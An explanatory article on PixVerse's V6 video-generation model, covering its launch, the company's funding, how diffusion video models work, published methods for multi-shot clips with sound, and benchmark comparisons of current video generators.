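# PixVerse V6: a video model that generates several shots with sound from one prompt

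## The launch, the company and how a video model works

PixVerse V6 is an artificial intelligence model that generates video from a prompt, a written description of the scene the user wants. It returns a clip, which is a single video file of up to 15 seconds at a resolution of up to 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels in the usual widescreen format), with sound if the user asks for it. A clip may contain one shot, meaning one continuous camera view, or several shots with cuts between them.

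V6 is a closed model. Customers can use it through PixVerse's platform or its API, which lets other software send requests to the model, but they cannot download it. Outsiders can therefore judge the clips V6 produces but cannot examine its design, and most descriptions of its abilities come from PixVerse itself.

### What PixVerse announced

PixVerse (2026) launched V6 with a press release from Singapore on 30 March 2026. The company claimed that V6 improves on its earlier models in camera work, acting and physical motion. It said that tracking shots and changes of viewpoint are more accurate and have fewer visual errors, facial expressions and body language stay continuous through scene changes, and objects collide more realistically. V6 can also show text in the picture, in English, Chinese and other languages. PixVerse put the most emphasis on V6's ability to make a short film of several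 shots from one prompt, with native audio, which is sound the model generates together with the picture. The company's example was a product advertisement, which would otherwise require separate editing and sound tools.

PixVerse claimed "measurable improvements" but gave no measurements in its release and named no test. It acknowledged weaknesses in precise control of direction in complex scenes and in consistency across large changes of space. The second weakness weakens the camera claim, since a camera that travels through several rooms and returns to the first needs that consistency.

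PixVerse's *V6*, the specification for developers, lists the model's hard limits. A video can last any whole number of seconds from 1 to 15, at 360p, 540p, 720p or 1080p, and the full 15 seconds is available at the highest resolution. The prompt can be up to 2,048 characters long, roughly 350 English words. With text input, the user also picks one of eight picture shapes, from very wide (21:9) to the upright format of a phone (9:16).

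Besides plain text, V6 accepts several kinds of starting material:

| Input mode | What the user supplies with the prompt | What V6 generates |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Nothing more | The whole clip |
| Image-to-video | One picture | A clip that animates the picture |
| First and last frame | Two pictures | The passage from one to the other |
| Extension | An existing clip | A continuation of it |
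| Reference-to-video | Pictures of a person, object or setting; later also video | A new clip in which they appear |

A single generation is limited to 15 seconds, but the extension mode can make a finished video longer. In PixVerse's *Changelogs*, a dated list of changes to the API, the launch entry for V6 covers four of the five modes and leaves out reference-to-video. That mode first appears for V6 on 21 May 2026, and PixVerse added video as reference material on 26 July. A review from April found V6 weak at keeping a face the same from clip to clip, but it may have tested the model without reference-to-video, the main tool for this.

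### The company

PixVerse is the name of both the product and, outside China, the company that makes it. In China the company is called 爱诗科技, or AIsphere in English, and offers a separate app, 拍我AI. Wang Changhu founded the company in April 2023, according to DoNews' *1.5亿用户、4000万美元ARR，爱诗科技迈入AI视频“决赛圈”* (2026). Wang had led visual technology at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and built its computer vision platform from scratch. Xie Xuzhang is a co-founder. The first PixVerse model, V1, came out in October 2023.

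Shortly before it launched V6, the company raised a Series C, a later-stage round of venture capital. Zhang (2026), in *AIsphere Raises USD300 Million*, put the amount at $300 million. Xie had told the Chinese business outlet LatePost that the original target was $100 million and that demand from investors pushed it up. *AI video startup AIsphere raises $300 million in record China funding* (CnTechPost, 2026) reported that the investment firm CDH Investments led the round and more than 20 institutions took part. Both articles took the amount from LatePost, so they count as one source for it.

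In July, the company raised more money and announced a total of 2.98 billion yuan for the whole Series C, a little over $400 million, as Caixin's *爱诗科技C轮融资29.8亿元 AI视频模型加注实时交互* (2026) reported. The technology and retail group Alibaba led this second part, according to DoNews. *All News*, PixVerse's page of announcements, also lists Alibaba as leader of the Series B round of September 2025. The July deal valued the company at more than $2 billion, according to 钟 (2026), in *爱诗科技完成29.8亿元C轮融资，阿里领投，PixVerse全球用户突破1.5亿*.

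In the V6 press release, PixVerse also reported over 100 million users in 175 countries. The figure was not new in March, since the company said in its funding statement that it had passed 100 million by September 2025. Later totals are higher, at 150 million in July 2026 and 170 million in November, but they count registered accounts. In July, 钟 gave both the 150 million total and a figure of about 15 million monthly users, or one for every ten accounts.

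### From V5 to V6, and what came after

PixVerse updates its models quickly. The table combines the API dates for the V models and C1 with the launch dates for R1 and R2.

| Date | Model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | V5 | General video |
| 2 December 2025 | V5.5 | General video |
| 12 January 2026 | R1 | Real-time world model |
| 26 January 2026 | V5.6 | General video |
| 29 March 2026 | V6 | General video |
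| 7 April 2026 | C1 | Film production |
| 23 September 2026 | R2 | Real-time world model |

V6 reached the API one day before the press release. Its predecessor, V5.6, had been the flagship for only two months, so an article from early 2026 that praises or faults "PixVerse" without a version number may not be about V6. C1 arrived nine days after V6 and did not replace it. PixVerse (2026) presented C1 as a separate model for film-makers, with more attention to action scenes and multi-panel storyboards.

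V6 takes a while to turn a request into a finished file. The R models are real-time world models, which produce an unending stream of picture and sound and change it while the user watches. According to ifanr's *爱诗科技PixVerse R2 破解Scaling难题* (2026), which closely follows the company's own account, R2 users can steer a character with the keyboard and type new instructions at any moment.

For a more independent look, the writer of Leiphone's *越大越强，不再是 LLM 的专利* recorded the browser's network traffic during a session with R2. Eight prompts sent in about two minutes all went into one continuous stream. The server registered a new prompt after a median of 1.33 seconds and reported it complete after 4.27. Leiphone notes that the shorter time marks a change in the system's state, not necessarily when the user sees the full effect.

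PixVerse appears not to have released a V7 by December 2026. The changelog lists no successor to V6 in its entries up to late September. In early November the company's list of posts, on the same page as PixVerse's *8 AI Video Generators Compared*, still featured V6 as the general model. Sina's *爱诗科技PixVerse 与 OpenAI 共同推出产品集成和创作者教育计划，高效打通 AI 创意全流程* (2026), published on 3 November, describes the V, C and R series but does not mention a new V model.

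Eight months is a long time for this company, which had released V5.5, V5.6 and V6 within four months. Rivals have advanced in the meantime, and PixVerse resells some of their models. Its platform now offers ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which generates up to 30 seconds of video at once, twice V6's limit.

### How a video model works

PixVerse has not explained how V6 works, but it probably follows the same basic design as most video generators published in recent years. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains.

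A video contains far too many pixels for a large network to process directly, so engineers first train a smaller network, called an autoencoder, to compress it. One half of the autoencoder turns the video into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the video from that grid. Each position in the latent represents a small block of the picture over a few successive frames. Compression loses some fine detail, which is one reason these models have trouble with small lettering and distant faces.

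The main network then learns to remove noise from latents. Take the latent *z* of a real video and a grid *ε* of pure random noise of the same size, and blend them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*z_t* = (1 − *t*) *z* + *t ε*

At *t* = 0 this is the clean video and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. In flow matching, a widely used version of the method, the network *f* receives the blend, the value of *t* and a caption *c* of the video. It predicts the difference *ε* − *z*, which is the direction from the video to the noise. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error of that prediction, averaged over a very large number of captioned videos and all noise levels.

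To generate a clip, the system runs this in reverse. It draws fresh noise, sets *t* to 1 and takes many small steps of size *Δ* away from the noise:

*z_(t−Δ)* = *z_t* − *Δ* · *f*(*z_t*, *t*, *c*)

Here *c* is the user's prompt, which a language network has turned into numbers. The early steps set the broad layout and movement, and the later ones add texture. Each step is a complete run of the main network, so the user's wait depends largely on the number of steps. Conventional diffusion models need more than 50, according to DoNews, whereas R1 needs one to four. That reduction is a major reason a real-time model is possible.

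The prompt often needs a stronger pull than training alone provides. A common remedy is to compute each step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and to exaggerate the difference:

*f*(guided) = *f*(empty) + *w* · [*f*(prompt) − *f*(empty)]

With *w* = 1 nothing changes. A larger *w* makes the result follow the prompt more closely, but a very large one tends to produce garish colours and stiff motion.

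The network inside *f*, usually a transformer in recent models, keeps the clip coherent. It cuts the latent into small patches. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how strongly each patch should influence every other. A patch that shows a woman's face in the twelfth second can therefore draw directly on the patches that showed it in the first. Attention also carries information about where the camera is heading and where a thrown ball should land. The network learns from regularities in its training videos how objects move and that a person stays the same person throughout a clip, but nothing in the arithmetic enforces either, so it can get both wrong.

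After the last step, the second half of the autoencoder turns the clean latent back into pixels. Models with native audio also produce a soundtrack, in the same process or a closely linked one.

The other input modes need only small changes to this scheme. For image-to-video, the system can compress the supplied picture and hold it fixed as the start of the latent, so only the rest begins as noise. First-and-last-frame generation fixes both ends. Extension uses the end of the existing clip as the fixed part. Reference pictures guide the network more loosely, through attention, and are not fixed as particular frames. Published models usually use these methods, but PixVerse may have chosen others.

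### Why length is costly

A worked example shows why the output of video models is measured in seconds. It uses a frame rate and compression typical of published models, because those of V6 do not seem to be public.

At 24 frames a second, a 15-second clip has 360 frames. A 1080p frame has 1,920 × 1,080 = 2,073,600 pixels, so the clip has about 746 million. Suppose the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4. The latent then measures 240 by 135 positions in space and 90 in time, or about 2.9 million positions, 256 times fewer than the number of pixels. A pixel holds three colour values and a latent position typically holds about 16 numbers, so the latent contains about 48 times fewer numbers than the clip.

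Many transformers also merge each two-by-two square of positions into one patch, which leaves about 729,000 patches. Attention compares every patch with every other, which takes about 531 billion comparisons (729,000 squared). A large network repeats this in each of its dozens of layers, at every step of noise removal.

| Clip | Frames | Latent positions | Patches | Pairs in one attention layer |
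|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 1080p | 120 | 0.97 million | 243,000 | 59 billion |
| 10 seconds, 1080p | 240 | 1.94 million | 486,000 | 236 billion |
| 15 seconds, 1080p | 360 | 2.92 million | 729,000 | 531 billion |
| 15 seconds, 360p | 360 | 0.32 million | 81,000 | 6.6 billion |

A clip three times as long has three times as many patches but nine times as many pairs of patches. Resolution has a larger effect, because a 1080p frame has nine times the pixels of a 360p frame and therefore 81 times as many pairs. Total computation rises less steeply than the number of pairs, since the work in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the number of patches. For long clips at high resolution, however, attention accounts for most of the computation.

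Engineers have several ways around the problem. They can restrict attention to patches that are close together, though this may make the video less consistent over time. They can compress the video more, which loses detail, or train the model to finish in fewer steps. They can also generate the video at a low resolution and enlarge it with a second network. V6 could be using any of these methods to produce 15 seconds of video at 1080p, and a customer who receives a 1080p file can't be sure whether the main model generated it at that resolution. Customers can't work this out from the price either, because PixVerse charges a flat rate per second at each resolution, however steeply its own costs may rise.

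### What PixVerse has not disclosed

PixVerse's press release, developer specification and product overview describe what V6 can do, but they don't give its architecture, size, training data or frame rate. They also omit the number of steps, the degree of compression and the resolution at which the main network works. No technical report on V6 appears to be public.

The API accepts a seed, a whole number that in a diffusion model fixes the starting noise so that a user can repeat a result. This fits the design described above but does not prove it, because any model that makes random choices can use a seed. PixVerse also says that V6 generates sound and picture simultaneously. This rules out a second model adding sound to a finished silent video, but leaves open whether one network generates both or two networks exchange information as they run.

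The company has said more about how its real-time models work. It described R1 as combining text, images, sound and video in a single sequence and generating each part of the stream from what came before. Leiphone refers to a technical report on R2. These accounts may not apply to V6, because the R models must respond instantly and V6 does not, and PixVerse lists them as a separate series.

Without such details, nobody outside the company can say why V6 should be better than V5.6. More realistic collisions, for instance, might come from a larger network, better-chosen training videos or extra training on clips that viewers liked. The apparent improvement might also just reflect PixVerse's choice of demonstration clips, which only independent tests can rule out.

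## Several shots from one prompt

PixVerse emphasised multi-shot films when it launched V6, but its *Capability matrix*, a table for developers, lists the feature for V5.5 and later models. V6 allows longer films than V5.6, whose price list gave clips of 5, 8 and 10 seconds, according to PixVerse (2026) in its own *PixVerse V6 Review in 2026*. It is harder to establish whether V6 also handles cuts better.

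### What counts as a multi-shot clip

Multi-shot generation means making a clip with two or more shots in one run, without editing separate clips together. A run is a single request that returns a single file. Some neighbouring techniques can give a similar result, or sit next to it in the same menu:

| Technique | What the user does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-shot generation | Sends one prompt that describes several views | One clip with cuts in it |
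| Joining clips | Generates each shot separately, then edits | Several clips; the user makes the cuts |
| Extension | Sends a finished clip and a prompt for what follows | A continuation from the clip's end, normally without a cut |
| First and last frame | Sends two pictures | One continuous passage between them |

Runware's *PixVerse V6*, a guide from a company that resells the model, includes an example made from a first and a last frame. The first frame shows a bare cherry branch, and the last shows the same branch in bloom. V6 fills the eight seconds between them with a single shot in which the buds open while the branch stays in place.

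A fast camera move into a new room is harder to classify. If the camera swings from a kitchen through a doorway into a bedroom in half a second, that is one shot because the view is continuous, even though nothing in the last frame was visible in the first. But film editors sometimes join two such swings filmed on different days and hide the cut in the blur, which makes two shots even if no viewer notices.

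In a real film, whether a move between rooms is one shot depends on whether the camera kept running. A generated clip has no camera, so we can judge only from the frames. It is reasonable to count one shot if the doorway and walls pass by in a way that connects the rooms. If the blur hides any connection, the count is a matter of convention.

### What has to survive a cut

A cut works when viewers believe both shots show the same scene. The people must keep the same faces, clothes and voices, the furniture must stay in place, and the light must come from the same source. But the framing or camera angle must change noticeably, because a cut to almost the same view looks like a mistake.

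The light and layout of a room have to stay consistent between shots, though they often look different from a new camera angle. When a film cuts back and forth between two people talking, a window on the left of one shot may belong on the right of the next, so the model can't simply copy the earlier picture. It also has to show the results of what happened between shots, such as a glass that someone has filled.

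This makes consistency awkward to measure. A model that keeps one view instead of making a requested cut will look extremely consistent, so a fair test must also check that the cuts are there.

### How published models make several shots

The most direct method removes the noise from all the shots together. *HoloCine* (2025) describes one such model, built on Alibaba's open video model Wan 2.2. The prompt has a general caption, which covers the characters, setting and plot, and one caption for each shot, with a marker at every cut. Patches of the latent for shot 2 can draw only on the general caption and the caption for shot 2. This determines what the network shows in each shot and where it cuts.

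The shots must still share information, or the hero would get a new face at every cut. HoloCine lets all patches within a shot influence one another, but between shots it passes only a summary, namely the patches of each shot's first frame. With *N* shots of *L* patches each and summaries of *S* patches, one attention layer makes about

*N* × (*L*² + *L* × *N* × *S*)

comparisons, where full attention would make (*N* × *L*)². Take the 15-second 1080p clip from the earlier example and divide it into three equal shots. Each shot has 243,000 patches and each summary 8,100, so the number of comparisons falls from 531 billion to about 195 billion. For a minute of video with twelve such shots, the saving is more than eightfold.

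HoloCine tests both parts on a smaller version of its model. This version scored 0.97 out of 1 for correct cuts with the separate captions and 0.63 without them. Without the summaries, an old man in one example changed appearance from shot to shot. The full model could bring back a blue magnet in the background after a shot that did not show it. But it failed when the story required a change. After a shot of water pouring into an empty glass, the glass was empty again.

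Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *StoryMem*, generated one shot at a time instead. Their system makes the first shot from its description alone and picks up to three frames from it as a memory. It keeps frames that differ clearly from one another and discards blurred ones. The network then receives these frames along with the description of the second shot, and the process repeats. In symbols, the probability of a whole video is approximately a product over its shots:

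*p*(video | script) ≈ ∏ *p*(*v_i* | *t_i*, *m_(i−1)*)

Here *v_i* is shot *i*, *t_i* its description and *m_(i−1)* the memory after the previous shot. The memory frames get negative positions in time, so the network treats them as earlier events and does not open the new shot with them. If the script specifies no cut between two shots, the system reuses the last frame of the first shot as the first frame of the second.

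This approach needs no multi-shot films for training. Zhang and colleagues used 400,000 five-second videos of single shots. On 30 stories of 8 to 12 shots, their system scored 0.51 for similarity between shots, compared with 0.46 for HoloCine and 0.39 for Wan 2.2 when it made each shot independently. The system had trouble with crowded scenes. In one story it lost track of a boy in a classroom. Repeating his bow tie and plaid shirt in the description of every shot fixed this.

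*ShotStream* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also generates video shot by shot, but for speed. A user can watch one shot before writing the next. The system stores frames from earlier shots separately from those of the current shot. It selects six frames from the earlier shots. After two shots, it takes three from each, and after four, it takes one from each plus two more from the latest.

The team trained a slow model that needs about 50 steps of noise removal, then a fast one that imitates it in four steps. In the last stage of training, the fast model continued from its own imperfect shots so that it would learn to stop errors from building up. It produces 16 frames a second at 832 by 480 pixels on one graphics processor. Luo and colleagues report that HoloCine needs about 25 minutes for 240 frames. Because the fast model makes shots in order, it can't adjust a finished shot to fit a later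 one, as a model that makes them all together can.

Another approach begins with still pictures. *STAGE* (2025) turns a story into a storyboard that describes each shot and its camera work. A trained model then makes a start picture and an end picture for every shot. An ordinary video model fills in the movement between the two, and the system joins the clips. This is automatic editing, but a customer who sent one request and received one file could not tell. HoloCine's developers and Zhang and colleagues both object that the pictures may match while the movement between them drifts, because the video model fills in each shot separately.

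Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIN*, added sound to the method of making all shots together. Their captions have three levels: the whole story, each shot, and each character's looks and voice. The shots and lines of dialogue also carry start and end times. A table of ones and zeros, *M*, controls which words each part of the video or soundtrack can use:

attention = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*d* + log *M*) *V*

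*Q* comes from the video or sound, *K* and *V* come from the caption, and *d* is the length of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. Where *M* is 1, its logarithm is 0, which changes nothing, and where *M* is 0, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the word gets no weight. *M* follows the cuts for the picture, but for a character's voice it follows the times when that character speaks, so a sentence can continue across a cut. Liu and colleagues trained the system on 800,000 samples of 3 to 15 seconds with one to six shots, similar to the clips V6 generates.

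PixVerse has not disclosed which of these methods V6 uses, if any. Runware's interface has a "thinking" setting that uses extra computation to interpret the prompt and plan the shots. This is consistent with a language model rewriting the prompt as a list of shots before the video model starts. Any of the methods above could use such a planner, so the setting is only weak evidence about which one V6 uses.

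### V6's multi-clip setting

An optional on-off API setting, generate_multi_clip_switch, controls the feature. According to PixVerse's specification, it works for text-to-video and image-to-video but not for extension or for first and last frames. PixVerse's *Fusion (Reference-to-Video)*, the July guide to using videos as references in V6, does not mention the setting.

Resellers disagree about the modes. EmpirioLabs' *Pixverse v6* lists the same two modes as PixVerse. Runware rules out multi-clip for plain text-to-video but allows it with one or two pictures, and its guide shows a vineyard film with several cuts between a supplied first and last frame. Runware may process requests differently before passing them on, or one of the documents may be wrong. Developers should test the combination they intend to use before building on it.

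Turning on the multi-clip setting does not guarantee cuts. Runware sent V6 the same picture of a handbag twice with the setting on. A prompt that only described the luxurious mood produced one slow camera move, while one written as a shot list ("Start with", "Cut to", "Shift to", "End on") produced four shots. C1, PixVerse's model for film-makers, has no such setting and takes its shots from the prompt alone.

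Runware also tested whether details stay consistent across shots by generating two films of a red scooter in Rome, with a list of features to preserve at the end of only one prompt. Without the list, the headlight changed shape, the seat changed texture and a small flag sticker disappeared by the last shot. All three stayed the same when the prompt included the list. This is a single pair of clips from a company that sells access to the model, but the failure is believable because Runware had no reason to advertise it.

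### A three-shot advertisement

PixVerse suggests using one 15-second generation for an advertisement with an opening that catches attention, a view of the product and a closing picture. It advises users to repeat the literal description of the subject in every shot, along with the same terms for place and light. A prompt for an invented flask could follow that advice like this:

> This 15-second product advertisement has three shots of five seconds each. Shot 1 is a wide shot from the front. A matte green steel flask with a cork lid and a white heron printed on the front stands on a grey rock beside a mountain lake. The low morning sun shines over the lake. The sound is wind and lapping water. Cut to shot 2, a close-up from the side. A hand in a red wool glove lifts the cork lid off the same matte green steel flask with a white heron printed on the front and pours steaming tea into a white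 enamel cup. The grey rock and the low morning sun over the lake are the same as in shot 1. The sound is tea pouring. Cut to shot 3, a medium shot from a low angle. The same matte green steel flask with a cork lid and a white heron printed on the front stands beside the white enamel cup, now full of tea. The grey rock and the low morning sun over the lake are the same as in shot 1. The camera moves slowly towards the flask. Keep the shape, colour and heron print of the flask identical in every shot.

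The prompt is about half the maximum length. The developer would set the video length to 15 seconds, choose a resolution and an aspect ratio, and switch on both audio and multi-clip. The API has a setting for the total video length but not for the length of each shot, so the developer can only request "five seconds each" in the prompt.

The prompt says "sun over the lake" because that remains true from every camera position, whereas "sun from the left" would be wrong as soon as the camera moved round the flask. To avoid the mistake HoloCine made with its glass, the third description states that the cup is full. All three descriptions mention the heron because a print is the kind of small detail that Runware saw vanish.

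Repeating the description does not guarantee the same flask, because many different flasks are matte green with a heron. A company with a real product would do better to start from a photograph in image-to-video mode, which also accepts the multi-clip setting. Even then, V6 would have no reference for any side of the flask that the photograph does not show. The quickest way to check the result is to compare the last frame before each cut with the first frame after it, looking at the print, lid, proportions and shadow direction.

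### How well current models do it

*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, May 2026) is the most thorough comparison. It tests 19 systems with 286 prompts, which ask for 2 to 15 shots, 7.7 on average. For these prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drafted 2,200 scripts, and six experts discarded most and corrected the rest. Each script describes the whole video first and then the framing, camera movement, light and sound of each shot. The default video length in the script-writing instructions is 15 seconds, so a 15-shot script allows about one second per shot.

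Before scoring a video, the test divides it at its cuts. A detection program proposes the boundaries, and Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3.5 checks the pieces and merges or splits them in up to two rounds. This check matters in cases like the swing into a new room, where a wrong shot count would make the later scores unreliable.

Twenty measures follow, and the method depends on what each one measures. Specialised programs judge well-defined matters, such as whether a person looks the same in two shots. For the logic of the story, Qwen3.5 answers multiple-choice questions written for that prompt. For layout, it first uses tools that locate objects and body positions. The team combines the results into eleven scores *d* between 0 and 1 and calculates

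overall = 100 × *c* × (*d*₁ + … + *d*₁₁) / 11

The factor *c* is a penalty based on the number of shots in the video relative to the number in the prompt, so a model that avoids cuts can't outscore others on consistency alone.

The resulting ranking agrees closely with that of human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order. The elaborate method seems worthwhile, since its multiple-choice questions reached a correlation of 0.850 on the logic of the story, compared with 0.600 for asking the same model directly for a score.

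The main results cover 16 systems, and Wei and colleagues broke down the scores by number of shots for ten of them. "Storyboard" means the system received a picture for each shot, and "dubbed" means a second model added the sound afterwards.

| System | Overall | Up to 4 shots | 5–10 shots | 11–15 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 75.92 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| LTX-2.3, storyboard | 72.63 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
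| Wan 2.7 | 72.26 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 72.25 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| HappyHorse | 71.89 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| Sora 2 | 71.19 | – | – | – |
| MoVA, storyboard | 70.32 | – | – | – |
| daVinci-MagiHuman, storyboard | 65.01 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| LTX-2.3, text only | 64.40 | – | – | – |
| Wan 2.2, storyboard, dubbed | 63.42 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman, text only | 60.65 | – | – | – |
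| ShotStream, dubbed | 58.85 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| LongLive, dubbed | 58.59 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 41.6 |
| JavisDiT++ | 57.51 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Helios, dubbed | 54.10 | – | – | – |
| JavisGPT | 53.95 | – | – | – |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 has a clear lead, and the next three systems are too close to rank. Surprisingly, one of them is LTX-2.3, an open model that makes single shots, which the testers joined together. A storyboard from Alibaba's image model raised its score by eight points, and its score for keeping the layout the same across cuts rose from 0.44 to 0.67. That is good evidence for starting from pictures, as STAGE does, despite the objection that each shot's movement is generated in isolation.

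ShotStream scored 0.28 on MSAVBench for layout across cuts, against 0.81 for Seedance 2.0. That is much worse than its developers' own study would suggest. In that study, 54 participants compared it with seven other systems, and about 88 per cent of their responses named it among the most visually consistent, but those systems were open models of similar, modest size.

More shots generally lower the score, but the decline is uneven. Kling 3.0 lost 3.5 points between the shortest and longest scripts, Wan 2.2 with dubbing lost 11.7, and LongLive lost 24.5. The scores of Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and HappyHorse fell up to the middle group and then recovered slightly. *CAST-Bench* (2026), a test from November, found a similar pattern for Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0. Its prompts include single shots, and the largest drop came between one shot and two. Scores rose and fell only slightly after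 that, so the first cut seems to cause most of the loss for the best models.

Wei and colleagues also conclude that dubbing a finished video is inadequate for multi-shot work. Their speech results support this. The number of wrong, missing or extra words, divided by the number of words in the script, was between 0.49 and 0.75 for the five commercial systems and between 1.00 and 7.55 for the four dubbed ones. Their claim about lip movements is weaker, because some dubbed systems matched or beat commercial ones. All four dubbed systems also used HunyuanVideo-Foley, a dubbing model that specialises in sound effects, and a model made for speech might have done better.

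The remaining three systems generate video from reference pictures and voices. Wan-R2V, the better of the two commercial ones, scored 0.37 for similarity to the reference face, while the open DreamID-Omni scored 0.05. Their voice scores were closer, at 0.66 and 0.54.

Some of the test's creators work at Alibaba, which made both Wan 2.7 and the model that acts as judge. A ByteDance model came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a judge from another company would have been a useful check. The only other judge the team tried was an older Qwen model, also from Alibaba.

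V6 is not among the 19 systems, although it had been on sale for about two months. CAST-Bench's comparison by number of shots also omits it. Among newer tests, *PersonaShot* (2026) checks whether people stay the same across shots and *MSBench* (2026) checks how well models follow a script, but neither is known to have scored V6. *TREND-10K* (2026), a collection of videos for training and testing programs that judge picture quality, lists V6 among its sources, so researchers can obtain clips from the model and could properly test its cuts.

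## Sound generated together with the picture

Native audio is speech, sound effects, ambient sound or music that a model generates together with the picture. Two related techniques also produce video with sound. In dubbing, a second model adds sound to a finished silent video. In audio-to-video, the user supplies a recording, usually of speech, and the model animates a face or a whole scene to fit it.

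Both methods finish one half of the result before starting the other. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *LTX-2* that this is a handicap whichever half comes first. Speech determines lip movements, but the room determines the echo. A dubbing model may receive a face whose mouth movements fit no sentence, and an audio-to-video model may receive a voice whose echo doesn't suit the room. HaCohen and colleagues work at Lightricks, which makes the joint model LTX-2, so they have a reason to take this view. Tests support their view for speech but much less for sound effects.

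### What goes wrong with each kind of sound

Speech has to contain the right words, come from the right character and match the lips. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *AVGen-Bench* that even capable models drop words or cut sentences short when the prompt contains long dialogue. Some open models produced gibberish when the prompt only implied that people were talking. LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) lists speech without lip movement among the common faults of such models.

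A sound effect, such as a door slamming, has to match the timing of the event on screen and the material involved, since a wooden door and a steel one sound different. *T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models failed to follow the prompt more often for sound effects than for speech or music.

Ambient sound, such as wind or traffic, has no single visible cause, so its exact timing matters little, but models can easily leave it out. Zhou and colleagues found that even the best systems omitted some layers of sound when a prompt asked for several at once, for example music, footsteps and speech.

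Generated music tends to sound convincing but have the wrong notes. When Zhou and colleagues asked for specific scales and chords, such as a C major scale, the models imitated the instrument well but played more or less random notes. This hardly matters for background music in an advertisement, but it would make a piano lesson video useless.

### How one run produces both

*Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025) describes an open model that makes five-second clips with sound. Its training clips have 121 frames, which an autoencoder compresses into a latent with 31 positions in time. For the soundtrack, the system calculates a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A second autoencoder compresses this chart into 157 positions of about 32 milliseconds each.

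The network has one branch for the picture and one for the sound. During training, the system blends each latent with its own noise but in the same proportion *t*, so picture and sound are always equally far from finished. Each branch predicts the direction from the noise to its clean latent, which is ordinary flow matching with the sign reversed, and training minimizes

total error = 0.85 × picture error + 0.15 × sound error

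The network learns synchronization indirectly, since neither term measures it. A picture of a dog opening its mouth, for example, helps the network predict where the bark is in a noisy soundtrack. This only works if the training clips are in sync. Low and colleagues kept a speech clip only if a detection program found the lips and voice within three frames of each other, because even a small share of bad clips had made the lip movements worse.

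The system starts each clip with two grids of noise, one for the picture and one for the sound, and removes the noise from both in parallel. In each of the network's 30 blocks, attention runs in both directions between picture and sound. If the prompt describes a woman walking down a stone corridor, the picture latent might contain a vague leg coming down about two seconds into the clip after a few steps. The sound positions near that time draw on it, and a faint thud begins to form. At the next step, the picture branch draws on the thud, which helps settle the frame in which the shoe touches the floor. A dubbing model works from a finished video, so it would have to find that frame and could not change its timing.

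The network also has to match each part of the soundtrack to the right moment of the picture. Position 20 in the picture latent is about 3.3 seconds into the clip, but position 20 in the soundtrack is only 0.6 seconds in. Low and colleagues therefore multiply the sound positions by 31/157, or about 0.197. Sound position 100, at 3.2 seconds, then becomes 19.7, which lines up with picture position 20.

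LTX-2 has an additional control for how strongly each half follows the other. It extends the guidance formula that makes a model follow its prompt more closely:

*f*(guided) = *f*(all) + *a* · [*f*(all) − *f*(no prompt)] + *b* · [*f*(all) − *f*(no partner)]

The soundtrack is the partner for the picture branch, and the picture is the partner for the sound branch. HaCohen and colleagues observed better synchronization with a larger *b*. They set *b* to 3 for both branches, and *a* to 3 for the picture and 7 for the sound. The extra term means each step needs three runs of the network, compared with two for ordinary guidance.

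After the last step, the sound needs two conversions. A decoder rebuilds the spectrogram, and a further network computes the sound wave from it.

### Two branches or a single stream

Ovi's two branches have the same architecture. The picture branch began as a version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2, and the team trained the sound branch from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech. This design reuses a proven video model, and the matching layers let the branches exchange information without conversion. But the sound branch takes up about half of the model's 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, although there is far less sound than picture to process. At LTX-2's rate of 25 positions a second, a 15-second soundtrack has 375 positions, while the picture in the earlier example of a 15-second 1080p clip had about 729,000 patches.

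LTX-2 has separate branches of unequal size, with 14 billion parameters for the picture and 5 billion for the sound. Because the branches are separate, a developer can also supply a finished video and generate only the sound, or supply the sound and generate only the video. Seedance 1.5 pro also has two branches, which interact through a joining module. After the main training, ByteDance tuned this model with a system that scores clips as people would on motion, appearance and sound quality.

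The open model daVinci-MagiHuman, released in March 2026, uses a single stream. It puts the words of the prompt, the picture patches and the sound positions into one long sequence and connects them all with ordinary attention (Chern, Teng and colleagues, *Speed by Simplicity*, 2026). The middle 32 of its 40 layers use the same parameters for all three, while the first four and last four have some separate parameters for each.

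The team argues against two branches because separate paths and connecting modules make the computation irregular and therefore harder to speed up. A faster version of MagiHuman, which needs only eight steps of noise removal, produces a five-second clip at 256p in 2 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. At 1080p it takes 38 seconds, because a second stage enlarges the small clip. The drawback of sharing a network is that developers can't give sound a smaller one.

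In the team's own tests, the single-stream model, MagiHuman, performed best. Its word error rate, measured by a speech-recognition program, was 14.6 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent for LTX-2.3 and 40.5 per cent for Ovi 1.1. In 1,000 comparisons with LTX-2.3, ten raters preferred MagiHuman 60.9 per cent of the time and LTX-2.3 21.9 per cent. But LTX-2.3 ranked above MagiHuman on MSAVBench, the multi-shot test described earlier, both with and without a storyboard.

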